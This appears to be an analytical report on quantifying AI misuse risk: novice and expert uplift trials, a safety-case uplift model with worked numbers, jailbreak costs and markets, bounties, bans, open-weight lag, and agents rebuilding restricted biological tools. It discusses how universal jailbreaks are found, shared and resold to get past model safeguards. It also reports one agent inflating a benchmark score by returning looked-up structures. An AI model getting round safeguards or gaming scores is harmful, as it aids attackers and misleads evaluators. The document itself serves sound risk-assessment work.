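That difference in checking helps explain why studies differ on who gains most from AI. When a computer can confirm the answer in minutes, the user doesn't need to understand it, and AI can replace a lot of expertise. If the only test is a week of laboratory work, someone has to judge the advice beforehand, which experts do much better than novices.

The biological studies fit this pattern fairly well. Novices gained a lot in writing protocols and answering questions, where the document was the result, and much less in the laboratory. Experts who tested Mythos Preview agreed that it helped most where the user knew least, though one warned that people may not notice errors outside their own field. In Anthropic's chemical tests of Mythos 5, by contrast, the model helped users more if they had more expertise and were better at drawing out its help. Sperisen and colleagues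 at RAND concluded that AI agents make hacking possible for novices. In software, an attacker usually finds out quickly whether something has worked.

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. If AI raises a novice's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.5% and an expert's from 20% to 30%, the novice's chance becomes five times as high and the expert's one and a half times as high, but the expert gains 25 times as many percentage points. A trial that reports only ratios will make novices look like the main concern, although the added risk depends on the gain in percentage points and on how many people of each kind make an attempt.

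There is less evidence about experts. In its February 2026 post, METR noted that trials of expert teams would be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at original research is difficult to define, and urged researchers to begin piloting them. Yet experts may be the people already using AI for dangerous work. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, discusses five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could be misused, and none of the scientists was an untrained novice.

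### From one group to another

If biologists with PhD-level training cannot write a complete protocol with an AI model, undergraduates using the same model presumably cannot either. Clymer and colleagues rely on this reasoning when they ask for testers who are more competent than the novices in their safety case. But failure by novices is almost no evidence about what experts can do. Active Site's trial of novices therefore cannot support the claim that AI is safe in the hands of a trained biologist, and its organisers do not make that claim.

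Even the safer inference can fail when the AI does most of the work, because its direction is reliable only while human skill still improves the result. In Anthropic's trial, five runs of Mythos Preview without human help produced protocols averaging 4.0 critical errors, slightly fewer than those of the biologists who worked with it. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that models often outscored the novices using them. Users who add little may do best by leaving the model alone, and a novice who does so could match a specialist who keeps interfering.

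Differences in circumstances matter as much as differences in skill. Active Site's participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which few attackers have. But they could not study at home, ask anyone for help or continue after eight weeks, and a committed attacker could do all three. Active Site paid them by the hour with a bonus for finishing, whereas the novice in Clymer and colleagues' safety case spends weeks on the attempt because they want to cause harm. Some of these differences make the participants more likely to succeed than an attacker and others make them less likely, and no one has measured by how much.

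A gain in one skill also does not produce an equal gain in harm. The Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters what they would conclude if a future version of the Active Site trial found a fivefold uplift. The forecasters associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak, according to *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

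## How is a measured cost turned into a risk estimate?

The forecasters had only their judgement to convert uplift in a laboratory into the risk of an outbreak. A developer who has measured the hours needed to defeat a safeguard must similarly convert them into a level of risk. In its post *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asks what developers should measure about their safeguards, and what value of that measure corresponds to a given level of risk. One answer is what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model, a set of formulas in their sample safety case, which AISI helped to write.

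### The uplift model

The formulas need four estimates about novices who set out to cause large-scale harm:

- *a* is the number of attempts a year.
- *D* is the average harm that a successful attempt does.
- *f*(*t*) is the distribution of willingness to pay. It gives the share of novices who will spend a time *t* on an attempt before giving up.
- *p*(*t*) is the chance that a novice who spends a time *t* succeeds.

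The expected harm per year is then

R = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

The integral is the average chance of success across novices who persist for different lengths of time. It multiplies the chance of success after each length of time by the share of novices who stop at that point, then adds up the results. If half of all novices quit after 20 days with no chance of success, and the other half work for 200 days and have a 10% chance, the average is 5%. With four attempts a year and 1,000 deaths per successful attempt, the risk is an expected 200 deaths a year.

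Clymer and colleagues apply the formula to a world without the AI assistant, a world where the assistant has no safeguards, and a world where it has them. Only the curve *p*(*t*) changes. The uplift that matters for release is the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant:

U = R(post) − R(none)

The formula for R(none) contains the curve for the unsafeguarded assistant. This must be a misprint, because the paper's definitions include a separate curve, *p*_none, for a world without the assistant. The formula as printed would make every safeguarded assistant appear at least as safe as no AI at all.

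Experts on the threat estimate *a*, *D*, *f* and the curve without AI. They estimate the curve for the unsafeguarded assistant from tests of what it can do. The curve for the safeguarded assistant follows from the red team's results:

*p*_post(*r*/*Q* + E(*r*)) = *p*_pre(*r*/*Q*)

Here *r* is the number of harmful requests that the assistant has answered, *Q* is the number of answers a novice can use per day, and E(*r*) is the total time spent getting past the safeguards for those *r* requests. A novice who can use three answers a day needs 30 days to work through 90 of them. If getting past the safeguards adds an hour to each request and a working day has eight hours, the same progress takes 30 + 90/8 = 41.25 days. The novice therefore has the same chance of success on day 41 with safeguards as on day 30 without them. In this model, safeguards reduce risk only by slowing people down, so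 that some give up before they finish.

To measure E(*r*), each tester works through a set of harmful requests, and graders score every answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unsafeguarded assistant). A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account, which gives the time added for bans. Testers may start with the easiest requests, whereas a real attacker needs answers in the order the project requires, so the test is likely to underestimate the effort evasion takes.

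### A project of 300 requests

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project needs 300 answers and a novice can use three a day, so the work takes 100 days with an unsafeguarded assistant. Without AI it takes 200 days. Only people who finish can succeed, and each has a 5% chance. There are 20 attempts a year, and each success kills 1,000 people. The time people are willing to spend follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 60 days, so about one in 60 of those still working gives up each day, and the share who last *t* days is e^(−*t*/60).

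| Situation | Days needed | Share who finish | Fall in finishers due to safeguards | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 200 | 3.6% | | 36 |
| AI without safeguards | 100 | 18.9% | | 189 |
| One 7-hour jailbreak | 100.9 | 18.6% | 1.5% | 186 |
| One hour of evasion per request | 137.5 | 10.1% | 46% | 101 |
| One 350-hour jailbreak | 143.8 | 9.1% | 52% | 91 |

A single seven-hour jailbreak, like the one the Institute's expert developed in 2025, adds less than a day to a 100-day project and hardly changes the risk. But an extra hour on each of 300 requests adds 300 hours. A developer can therefore gain more from making every request slightly harder than from making the first success much harder, unless the first success takes hundreds of hours.

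Safeguards that take an hour to evade for each request reduce the uplift, meaning the deaths that AI adds, from 153 a year to 65, a fall of 57%. The total risk falls by a smaller percentage because it includes 36 deaths a year that would happen anyway.

If persistence is exponentially distributed, the number of finishers falls by a fraction 1 − e^(−E/60), where E is the evasion time in days and 60 is the attackers' mean persistence in days. The length of the project has no effect on this percentage. With a mean of 30 days, an hour per request would cut the number of finishers by 71%, and with a mean of 180 days by only 19%. The shape of the distribution matters too. If it had a longer tail, so that each doubling of the time halved the number of attackers still trying, the hour per request would cut finishers by 27% and the 350-hour jailbreak would cut them by 30%. No red team can determine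 which curve is right, because the curves describe attackers whom nobody has surveyed.

An average evasion time can also mislead. If half the attackers found the 350-hour jailbreak within a day and the rest needed about 87 days, the average would be the same, but the number of finishers would fall by 39% instead of 52%, because the safeguard would barely delay the faster half. Clymer and colleagues avoid this problem by treating E(*r*) as a range of possible times with their probabilities, which requires results from many testers.

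The formula can also give a death toll lower than that of a world without AI. If evasion took 120 days, for example, it would give 26 deaths a year, because it ignores the attackers who would then stop using the assistant and proceed without it.

### Six assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions and admit that some are false. They say a developer can make all six conservative by choosing values that overstate the risk. This is easier for some assumptions than for others.

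They assume that a novice must spend at least two weeks on the project to succeed. This is plausible for laboratory work, but less so for hacking, where one working exploit may be enough. They acknowledge that their argument is hard to justify where a few requests could lead to great harm.

The model fixes the number of attempts per year, *a*, and spreads them evenly over time. AI may change that number by persuading people that they could succeed. Righetti tested the effect of such a change in the model of lone attackers who try to start an epidemic. Raising the share of science graduates who can make a virus to 10% left expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising the number who would try to one per million left them below 33,000. Doing both raised them above 100,000. A developer who keeps *a* at its present level could therefore miss most of the added risk. The model also leaves out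 the possibility that safeguards discourage people from ever starting, which makes it overstate the risk.

Assuming that attempts are independent of one another has little effect on the estimate of average harm, because averages can be added even when events are linked. Ten attempts with a 1% chance each produce 0.1 successes on average whether or not the attackers know each other. Links do matter when they change the chance of success. Someone who shares a jailbreak reduces the evasion time for everyone who receives it, and an early attack may alert the police to later ones.

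In these formulas, AI affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. Because experts estimate the curve with the assistant separately, the formulas can account for an assistant that raises the chance of success at every stage, but not for one that makes a successful attack worse, since *D* is the same with and without AI. Righetti considers a scenario in which AI also helps find a more dangerous virus, raising the average death toll of an epidemic from 2.5 million to 10 million. Expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000 a year, mostly because the average epidemic is deadlier.

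In the formulas, novices make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards. Real attackers would probably ask the assistant only for what they could not easily find elsewhere. If textbooks supplied 200 of the 300 answers with no extra time, an hour of evasion per request would add 100 hours instead of 300, and the number of finishers would fall by 19% instead of 46%. People also respond to how a safeguard works. In their study of biology problems, Zhang and colleagues found that the models' safeguards barely hindered novices, and that outright refusals were often less effective than plausible but wrong answers. A wrong answer may lead to weeks of failed work, far more than the time needed to ask again after a refusal. The formulas leave out those weeks because the red team measures only time spent evading the safeguards.

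Finally, novices use a fixed number of answers a day and gain little from more. Clymer and colleagues set this limit at three in their example, based on expert judgement. The developer retrains its safeguards every 24 hours against the jailbreaks it has detected, so a real attacker might get three useful answers before a jailbreak stops working. To reproduce this in the test, the developer also retrains after every three answers that a tester obtains. An attacker who could use 300 answers in one day, for example by passing them to software that acts on them, might finish the project with a single jailbreak before the next update.

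The model is one part of a longer argument. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, point out that high confidence in the conclusion of a safety case requires extremely high confidence in every claim beneath it. The argument by Clymer and colleagues contains ten claims that rest directly on evidence, much of it expert judgement. If each were 95% likely to be true and they were independent, the chance that all ten were true would be about 60%. If one were false, the system might still be safe, since the developer may have left a margin elsewhere, but the argument would no longer show that it is.

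### One month to respond

A safeguard can weaken after release, when far more people are looking for a way past it. Clymer and colleagues therefore propose that the developer keep testing and, if it sees the risk rising towards its limit, fix the problem within a month, withdrawing the assistant if necessary. They also propose that testers search forums as attackers would, and that the developer buy jailbreaks on black markets whenever the price falls to what a novice might pay.

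They call the month arbitrary. To check whether it is short enough, they simulated the worst case, in which someone suddenly releases a universal jailbreak and the safeguards stop working altogether. The risk took three months to rise above the limit, because people who start an attempt after the release need months to finish it.

The simulation also assumes that an assistant with broken safeguards behaves like one that never had any, that a novice partway through a project keeps their progress and continues at the faster pace, and that news of the jailbreak does not lead more people to try or to start sooner. The last assumption is doubtful, because a public jailbreak of a famous model would attract attention, including from people who had given up.

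The three-month figure also depends on the invented inputs. In the 300-request project, with an hour of evasion per request, successes would rise by more than a third as soon as the jailbreak appeared, because people who were nearly done would finish sooner. In the long run, successes would almost double. A developer with a limit of 130 deaths a year would exceed it immediately, since the rate would jump from 101 to about 139.

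The month for repair starts when the developer notices the problem. If a small group used a jailbreak privately for two months before anyone reported it, a one-month repair would use up the whole margin in the simulation. A one-month repair is at least achievable, since Anthropic returned Fable 5 to the market with a new classifier in 19 days.

### Budgets instead of hours

The uplift model covers only novices. Someone who claims that an attack is too expensive may be thinking of a much more varied population, and may know the attack's cost in dollars rather than hours. A second invented example applies a dollar threshold to such a population.

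Suppose there are 1,000 hobbyists, 50 organised groups and five states. Budgets within each class follow a log-normal distribution, which means their base-10 logarithms follow a bell curve, here with a standard deviation of 0.7. About two thirds of the hobbyists therefore have between $200 and $5,000. Everyone who can afford the attack tries it once, and every success does the same harm. The defender raises the attack cost to $10,000.

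| Class | Number | Median budget | Chance of success | Expected successes before | Number who can still pay | Expected successes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | 1,000 | $1,000 | 0.1% | 1.00 | 77 | 0.08 |
| Groups | 50 | $100,000 | 1% | 0.50 | 46 | 0.46 |
| States | 5 | $50 million | 30% | 1.50 | 5 | 1.50 |
| Total | 1,055 | | | 3.00 | 128 | 2.04 |

The threshold excludes 88% of the actors and removes 32% of the expected harm. Almost all of that reduction comes from the hobbyists, who are numerous, though each is very unlikely to succeed. Half of the harm comes from five states that the threshold does not affect.

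This result depends heavily on the assumption that all five states try. A state may have little reason to carry out this particular attack, so the table below shows the result if each state has only a one in ten or one in a hundred chance of trying.

| Threshold | Actors excluded | Harm removed if every state tries | If one state in ten tries | If one state in a hundred tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
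| $1,000 | 47% | 17% | 30% | 33% |
| $10,000 | 88% | 32% | 58% | 63% |
| $100,000 | 97% | 42% | 76% | 82% |
| $1 million | 99% | 49% | 89% | 96% |

A $10,000 threshold excludes the same share of actors whatever is assumed about governments' intentions, but the share of harm it removes ranges from a third to nearly two thirds depending on that assumption. If all the states attempt an attack, raising the threshold from $10,000 to $1 million increases the harm removed only from 32% to 49%.

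The estimate multiplies the chance that a state tries by the harm its attack would do. So if only one state in ten tries, but a state's attack would do ten times as much harm as anyone else's, the $10,000 threshold again removes 32% of the risk.

The example also overstates the remaining risk by treating everyone with enough money as willing to spend all of it. But people without the money can borrow, find a sponsor or use a cheaper method, so treating them all as stopped understates the risk. Budgets also vary widely among groups, and most of the jihadi cells that Oftedal studied had budgets closer to those of these hobbyists.

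### Nine scenarios of cybercrime

Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, and their collaborators published a much larger set of estimates in December 2025. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, calculate the expected loss from a type of attack as

loss per year = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success

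If 100 gangs each make ten attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed and each success costs the victim $200,000, the loss is $10 million a year. If AI raised each of these four factors by 20%, the loss would roughly double, because 1.2⁴ is about 2.07. An evaluation that measures only the chance of success would miss most of that increase.

The nine scenarios range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states, with attackers graded on RAND's five levels. To estimate the chance of success, the researchers split an attack into as many as 14 stages, such as getting into a network and then moving through it. An attack succeeds only if every stage does, so they multiplied the chances of success for each stage. They used police reports, industry data and past cases to estimate losses in a world with little or no useful AI. Experts then judged how each factor would change if AI could solve progressively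 harder hacking problems from two public tests, Cybench and BountyBench.

The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine took part. Each had to make 50 estimates twice for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers asked an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five different security specialists, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

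Access to the AI systems of late 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios. It fell in the other two, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts thought that AI tools might slow down or mislead these attackers, who already work well without them. The simulated experts also often gave narrower ranges than the original estimates and left out the rare, very large losses, which lowers the average even if AI changes nothing. Murray and colleagues suspect that this explains part of the fall.

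AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. None of the four factors accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios, although the number of attempts per actor was never the largest contributor. If that is right, the assumption by Clymer and colleagues that AI changes only the time an attempt takes fits cybercrime poorly, since AI may also attract more criminals and increase the damage each one does.

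Human and simulated experts both estimated one scenario, which gives some idea of the errors. Their probability estimates were within 6% of each other on average. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts' estimates were often lower, by as much as 70%. These gaps grow when the factors are multiplied. If the simulated experts put the numbers of actors and attempts and the damage all 70% lower, their total would be about 37 times smaller. The humans' actual estimates of the total increase in risk were larger, in places by more than a factor of ten. The risk estimates for the eight scenarios without human experts may therefore be too low.

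Murray and colleagues "do not recommend making use of the exact numbers for decision-making". They think it is more useful to compare scenarios and to let experts see exactly where they disagree. The estimates are also a year old, which is a long time for a forecast based on the best AI available when it was made.

The researchers assume that attackers have full use of the AI, because jailbreaks still worked on leading systems. They suggest that later versions multiply the result by the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards. The uplift model could supply such a number. In the 300-request project, 54% of the attackers who would otherwise finish still do so when each request takes an hour of evasion, so the multiplier would be 0.54. But that figure comes from hypothetical attackers who work for months. A criminal gang that earns money every week would have a different multiplier,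 probably much closer to 1.

### Forecasts of epidemics

Righetti's model starts with lone attackers trying to cause an epidemic about 0.017 times a year. After allowing for attackers who fail or get caught, and for a 20% chance that a released virus spreads widely, it gives a 0.15% chance of such an epidemic each year. In Righetti's scenario with AI help, the chance rises to about 1%.

That is a sevenfold increase. It is smaller than the roughly tenfold rise in the number of capable people because few of the newly capable people are trained biologists, the group most likely to try.

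The resulting risk estimates are very uncertain. Righetti's 90% range for the AI scenario runs from 0.15% to 13% a year. The reviewers' median estimates were somewhat lower, rising from 0.1% to 0.6%. Their uncertainty grew at each step of the calculation. The range for the number of capable people spanned about a factor of ten, the range for the chance of an epidemic a factor of a hundred, and the range for expected deaths a factor of a thousand. A measured attack cost affects only part of this calculation, so measuring it more precisely would narrow the final range very little.

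An alternative is to ask people for the final number directly. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records. The question was how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. These are the experts' median answers:

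| Condition | Chance in 2028 |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with strong AI safeguards and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

The last row implies that the precautions would remove about nine tenths of the risk that AI adds. This is the most direct evidence that experts think safeguards can work against such a threat, but it does not show how much the AI safeguards contribute on their own, because the condition in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* combined several measures. Leading models would have to be closed and protected against jailbreaks, and the major economies would require companies that make DNA to check their customers and orders.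 Someone who defeated the AI safeguards would still have to get past the DNA suppliers' checks.

The experts were asked to imagine safeguards that work, without being told how many hours or dollars it would take to defeat them. A developer therefore cannot use their answer to judge whether seven hours is enough. The answer could support a higher standard of protection, provided a red team separately showed that the safeguards meet it.

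The forecasters also misjudged the timing. Most expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did so in a test in April 2025, a few months after the survey. Anyone who accepts the forecasts therefore has to start from the 1.5% in the second row, before any precautions, rather than the 0.3% in the first.

A later survey shows how such forecasts respond to evidence. Before the results of Active Site's laboratory trial came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to estimate the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028. The median was 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold spread. The trial then found no clear benefit from AI. Of the 65 people who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%.

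In this survey, the institute counts accidental releases as well as deliberate ones, and making an attack more expensive does not make a laboratory accident less likely. The follow-up answers agreed more closely than the first ones, but the respondents had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial's results, so they may have moved towards the group's view without becoming more accurate.

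## When does a cost threshold fail?

A developer who feeds a red team's hours into a risk model usually assumes that every attacker faces the full attack cost. Real attackers can often avoid some of it by copying someone else's method, hiring or stealing what they lack, reusing tools they already own, switching to a different system, or waiting until the cost drops.

### One finder, many users

A cost threshold can fail because whoever finds a jailbreak can share it at almost no cost. Suppose that finding a universal jailbreak costs $14,200, FAR.AI's lower limit for the two models that withstood its search. If 100 people split the bill, each pays $142. If one attacker pays the full amount and posts the method on a forum, the readers pay nothing.

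People who find jailbreaks have reasons to share them. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) cite Anthropic's warning that a malicious researcher may sell a jailbreak on a black market if there are no well-paid, legitimate ways to report it. Others publish jailbreaks out of frustration with a company, for attention, or to force a quick fix.

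#### How fast companies patch

A seller needs time to recover the cost of discovery, so a quick fix can make the trade unprofitable. Suppose ten people a day pay $100 each for the jailbreak that cost $14,200 to find. The seller breaks even after just over 14 days. If the company blocks the method within a week, the seller loses $7,200. If it takes 19 days, as it did with Fable 5, the seller makes $4,800. Anthropic's 19 days included waiting for the government to lift its order. Someone who gives a jailbreak away isn't trying to recover the cost, so a patch only limits how long the method works.

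Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* sets a target of seven days for fixing a flaw in ordinary software that Anthropic has reported and attackers are already exploiting, with up to seven more if the software's maintainers ask for them. Jailbreaks have no common deadline. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that AI companies decide alone when to update their safeguards and do not promise to act on a report.

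Only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a definite way to report jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude them from their programmes for reporting flaws. Google relies on buttons inside its product that let users complain about an answer but not describe the method that produced it. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI evidence that a universal jailbreak had drawn chemical weapon instructions from its model, and received only an automated reply. Both writers have an interest in the issue, since Gleave runs FAR.AI and Barton-Cooper looks for jailbreaks, but anyone can check which companies accept reports.

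#### Bounties and bans

Rewards can reveal jailbreaks quickly. In February 2025 Anthropic challenged the public to get past experimental safeguards. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 people took part in more than 300,000 chats over one week. Four teams shared $55,000, and one of them had a universal jailbreak. The advertised prize for a universal jailbreak was $20,000, less than the budget of the novice in Clymer and colleagues' safety case. A bounty of that size may persuade an honest finder to report a method, but a novice with savings could offer the finder as much.

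Confidentiality rules weaken the effect. Participants in Anthropic's and OpenAI's bounties for weapons-related jailbreaks must sign agreements not to discuss what they found, and Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that a participant whose method works on several companies' models may not be clearly allowed to tell the other companies. One company can then fix the flaw while its competitors' models remain vulnerable. Anthropic's newer channel for hacking-related jailbreaks, which pays nothing, however, lets people report to every affected company.

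Bans work more slowly than the attacks they are meant to stop. When Anthropic detected the hacking campaign it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, it spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it found them. By then the group had tried to get into roughly 30 organisations and succeeded in a few. Bans may be more effective against a project that takes months. If a novice lost an account after every three answers and needed an hour to open another, the 300-request project in the previous section would take 100 hours longer, and 19% fewer novices would finish it. A supplier with a stock of ready-made accounts could remove most of that delay.

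### Skill and access for hire

Criminals routinely pay others to do what they cannot do themselves. Booter services sell denial-of-service attacks to teenagers for a few dollars. Ransomware developers lease their software to less skilled partners for a share of each ransom, often 20% to 30%. Other specialists break into company networks and sell the access.

A dollar threshold is especially unreliable when a tool's developer is paid by results. Suppose a ransomware program cost $100,000 to develop. A partner with $1,000 can still use it, because the developer collects only when a victim pays.

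Such a market already exists for AI systems. In a lawsuit that became public in January 2025, Microsoft accused a foreign group of collecting customers' login details from public websites and using them to get into AI services. Microsoft said the group had written software to get around the services' safeguards and resold the access with instructions for producing harmful content. The group's buyers didn't need their own jailbreak or account, and a ban would have applied to the customer whose login details it had stolen.

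Attackers can also steal the tools of a much stronger attacker. RAND lists several US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft among the organisations that have suffered severe breaches despite heavy spending on security. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency. The following month the WannaCry ransomware used one of them to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier, but the owners of those computers had not installed it. An AI company that hosts its own model has an advantage over Microsoft because it can update the safeguards for every user at once.

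Models themselves can leak as well. RAND knows of at least one leading model, and possibly a second, that leaked beyond recall.

Hiring helps a thief more than a mass murderer. A ransomware developer takes a share of the ransoms, but an epidemic brings in no money, and a supplier who knowingly helps to cause one risks far worse than a fraud conviction. Any supplier might also inform on the attacker, which is why Aum Shinrikyo avoided legitimate sellers of bacteria.

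This protection depends on the supplier knowing what the customer wants. Someone who sells a jailbreak for writing scam emails may never find out that one buyer is using it for something else, and a universal jailbreak, by definition, works for both. Companies can reduce the danger by adding separate safeguards for the most dangerous subjects, as they already do to some extent for biology, so that a jailbreak sold to fraudsters does not also work there.

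### What a state pays for one more attack

Security specialists often measure a system's security by what it would cost to break in from scratch. RAND gives the example of an estimate that a method of taking over the Chrome browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop. It warns that this misrepresents states, which maintain such tools permanently and reuse them many times, so each additional attack costs them much less than the full price.

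The cost per use of an attack tool depends on how often the tool gets caught. Suppose each use of a $500,000 tool for breaking into a browser carries a 2% chance that the victim discovers the method and reports it to Google, which then fixes the browser. The tool lasts for 50 uses on average, so each use costs $10,000. If the chance were 50%, the tool would last for two uses on average and each would cost $250,000. A defender who gets better at noticing attacks therefore raises a state's cost per use, even if the browser is no harder to break into.

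The chance of discovery currently seems low. According to RAND, most campaigns by the most capable groups last for years before anyone finds them.

States spend so much on cyber operations that the price of any single attack is small by comparison. RAND cites a 2020 US Defense Department budget of at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations and a further $2.6 billion for training. North Korea allegedly spends $400 million to $800 million a year, and the lower figure would buy 800 browser attacks at $500,000 each. An FBI director implied that China had more than 175,000 hackers. These numbers come from budgets, press reports and officials trying to persuade, so they show only the rough scale of state resources.

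For a state, skilled people are probably scarcer than money. According to RAND's account of a press report, US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, which is few for a country of that size and suggests that they had to choose among targets. In Becker's terms, the best alternative use of a team's time counts as a cost. A defence that would occupy 100 specialists for a year may therefore lead a state to choose another target, even though it could easily pay their salaries, but not if the defended target is the one it wants most.

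### Switching to another model

An attacker who cannot get past one model's safeguards can use a different model. A fair comparison subtracts the time it takes to unlock each model from the time that model saves. Suppose the best model would save 100 hours on a project but takes 350 hours to jailbreak, while an open-weight model saves 60 hours and takes one hour to unlock. The attacker uses the weaker model and saves 59 hours overall. The best model's safeguards have denied the attacker 41 hours of help, and the red team's 350-hour figure does not enter into that calculation.

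FAR.AI's attack costs, about $100 to $200 on Grok 4.5 and more than $14,200 on Fable 5, also give attackers a reason to switch from one commercial model to another. Researchers switch models too. A team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, wanted to test Claude Fable 5 on rebuilding biological software, but the model refused and the team used four others.

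An attacker who switches to an open-weight model loses whatever the weaker model cannot do, so the size of the gap matters. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by AISI in July 2026, compared models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated company networks. The best open-weight model tested, the Chinese GLM-5.2, did about as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier, and about as well on the networks as closed models released nearly seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Safeguards barely hindered the tests. Weeks later AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, it beat GLM-5.2 but still trailed the leading US models by a wide margin, and it helped to write attacks without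 refusing.

The other estimates from late 2026 measure the lag differently. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index of hacking tests kept by the research group Epoch AI. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the lag from the length of the tasks that models can complete. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counts the days between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it.

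| Source | Date | What it compares | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking tests | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Second half of 2026 | Hacking tests | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks | Best available | About 4.4 months |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | General ability | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

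Open models trail closed ones by roughly three to seven months, with hacking at the longer end. It is less clear whether the gap is closing. Mozilla estimates that task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, which would close the gap within a year if both rates held. But AISI cautions that its July result does not predict whether open models will repeat the sudden jump in hacking ability that closed models made in April 2026, and Kimi K3's results suggest that open models had not made that jump by the summer.

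### Rebuilding a restricted tool

Some developers of specialised biological software publish a paper about it but don't release the software, either because they want to sell it or to prevent misuse. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild such a tool from its description, using three tools of increasing complexity. Each agent got the training data, either the full paper or only its abstract, and 12 hours on one graphics processor, without internet access.

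They then scored each copy on one measure as a percentage of the original's result. The table gives the best of three attempts for agents that had the full paper. Kimi K3 and Qwen are open-weight models.

| Agent | Molecule design (closed tool) | Protein sequences (public tool) | Protein structures (public tool) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 101% | 113% | 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 94% | Did not attempt the task as set |
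| Kimi K3 | 100% | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 100% | 82% | 55% |
| Average cost of an attempt, all agents | $12.73 | $19.22 | $31.24 |

A score above 100% means the agent tuned its copy to that one measure, and the copy may be worse in other ways. On the hardest tool, GPT-5.6 Sol scored highly by returning structures it had looked up, and the copies by Opus and Qwen lacked features found in nearly all of the original's output. Muthupandiyan and colleagues count no attempt on that tool as a clear success. They are cautious about what the failure proves, because the tool's own published training code scored zero in the same 12 hours.

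The first column should most worry a developer who restricts a dangerous tool, because the original has never been public. But that tool is also the simplest of the three, and the share of valid molecules is a poor measure for telling a good copy from a mediocre one. Memory may have helped the agents copy the second tool. An AI judge saw signs that they remembered the original in 17 of 24 attempts, compared with only three of 24 for the closed tool.

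Withholding the details made little difference. On the protein sequence tool, agents that read the whole paper averaged 92% and those that read only the abstract averaged 85%. But every agent received the training data, which an outsider would have to find. Muthupandiyan and colleagues suggest that controlling sensitive data may deserve more attention than hiding code, and their results support this conclusion better than any other.

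An attacker may find it easier to alter a public tool than to rebuild a private one. The newsletter post *Five Things* (2026) describes a GovAI case study in which an AI engineer with no background in biology used a coding agent to reverse a restriction on a public biological model. The work took two days in March 2026. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black conclude in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that biosecurity has to adapt to people who can modify or build such models. AISI reported in October that leaving dangerous data out of a protein model's training works as a safeguard, but may stop working if someone else trains the model further. An engineer who can make a model work still has to judge its output and do the laboratory work, and Active Site's novices mostly failed at that stage.

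### What a few months are worth

Guarding the best models still delays attackers who will eventually have an equivalent. Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* explains how defenders should use this delay, the adaptation buffer that the UK AI Security Institute also counts on. She argues that training the best model gets more expensive every year, while matching any particular level of ability gets cheaper. A government can keep track of the few companies at the frontier, but to keep a fixed level of ability out of everyone's hands it would have to police more and more people, eventually including owners of gaming computers.

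Toner therefore wants governments to use the buffer to prepare. Her examples include helping operators of power grids and similar systems improve their security, checking orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many diseases. She sees two ways to lengthen the buffer: delaying the spread of dangerous models a little, and forecasting their abilities earlier so that preparation can start sooner.

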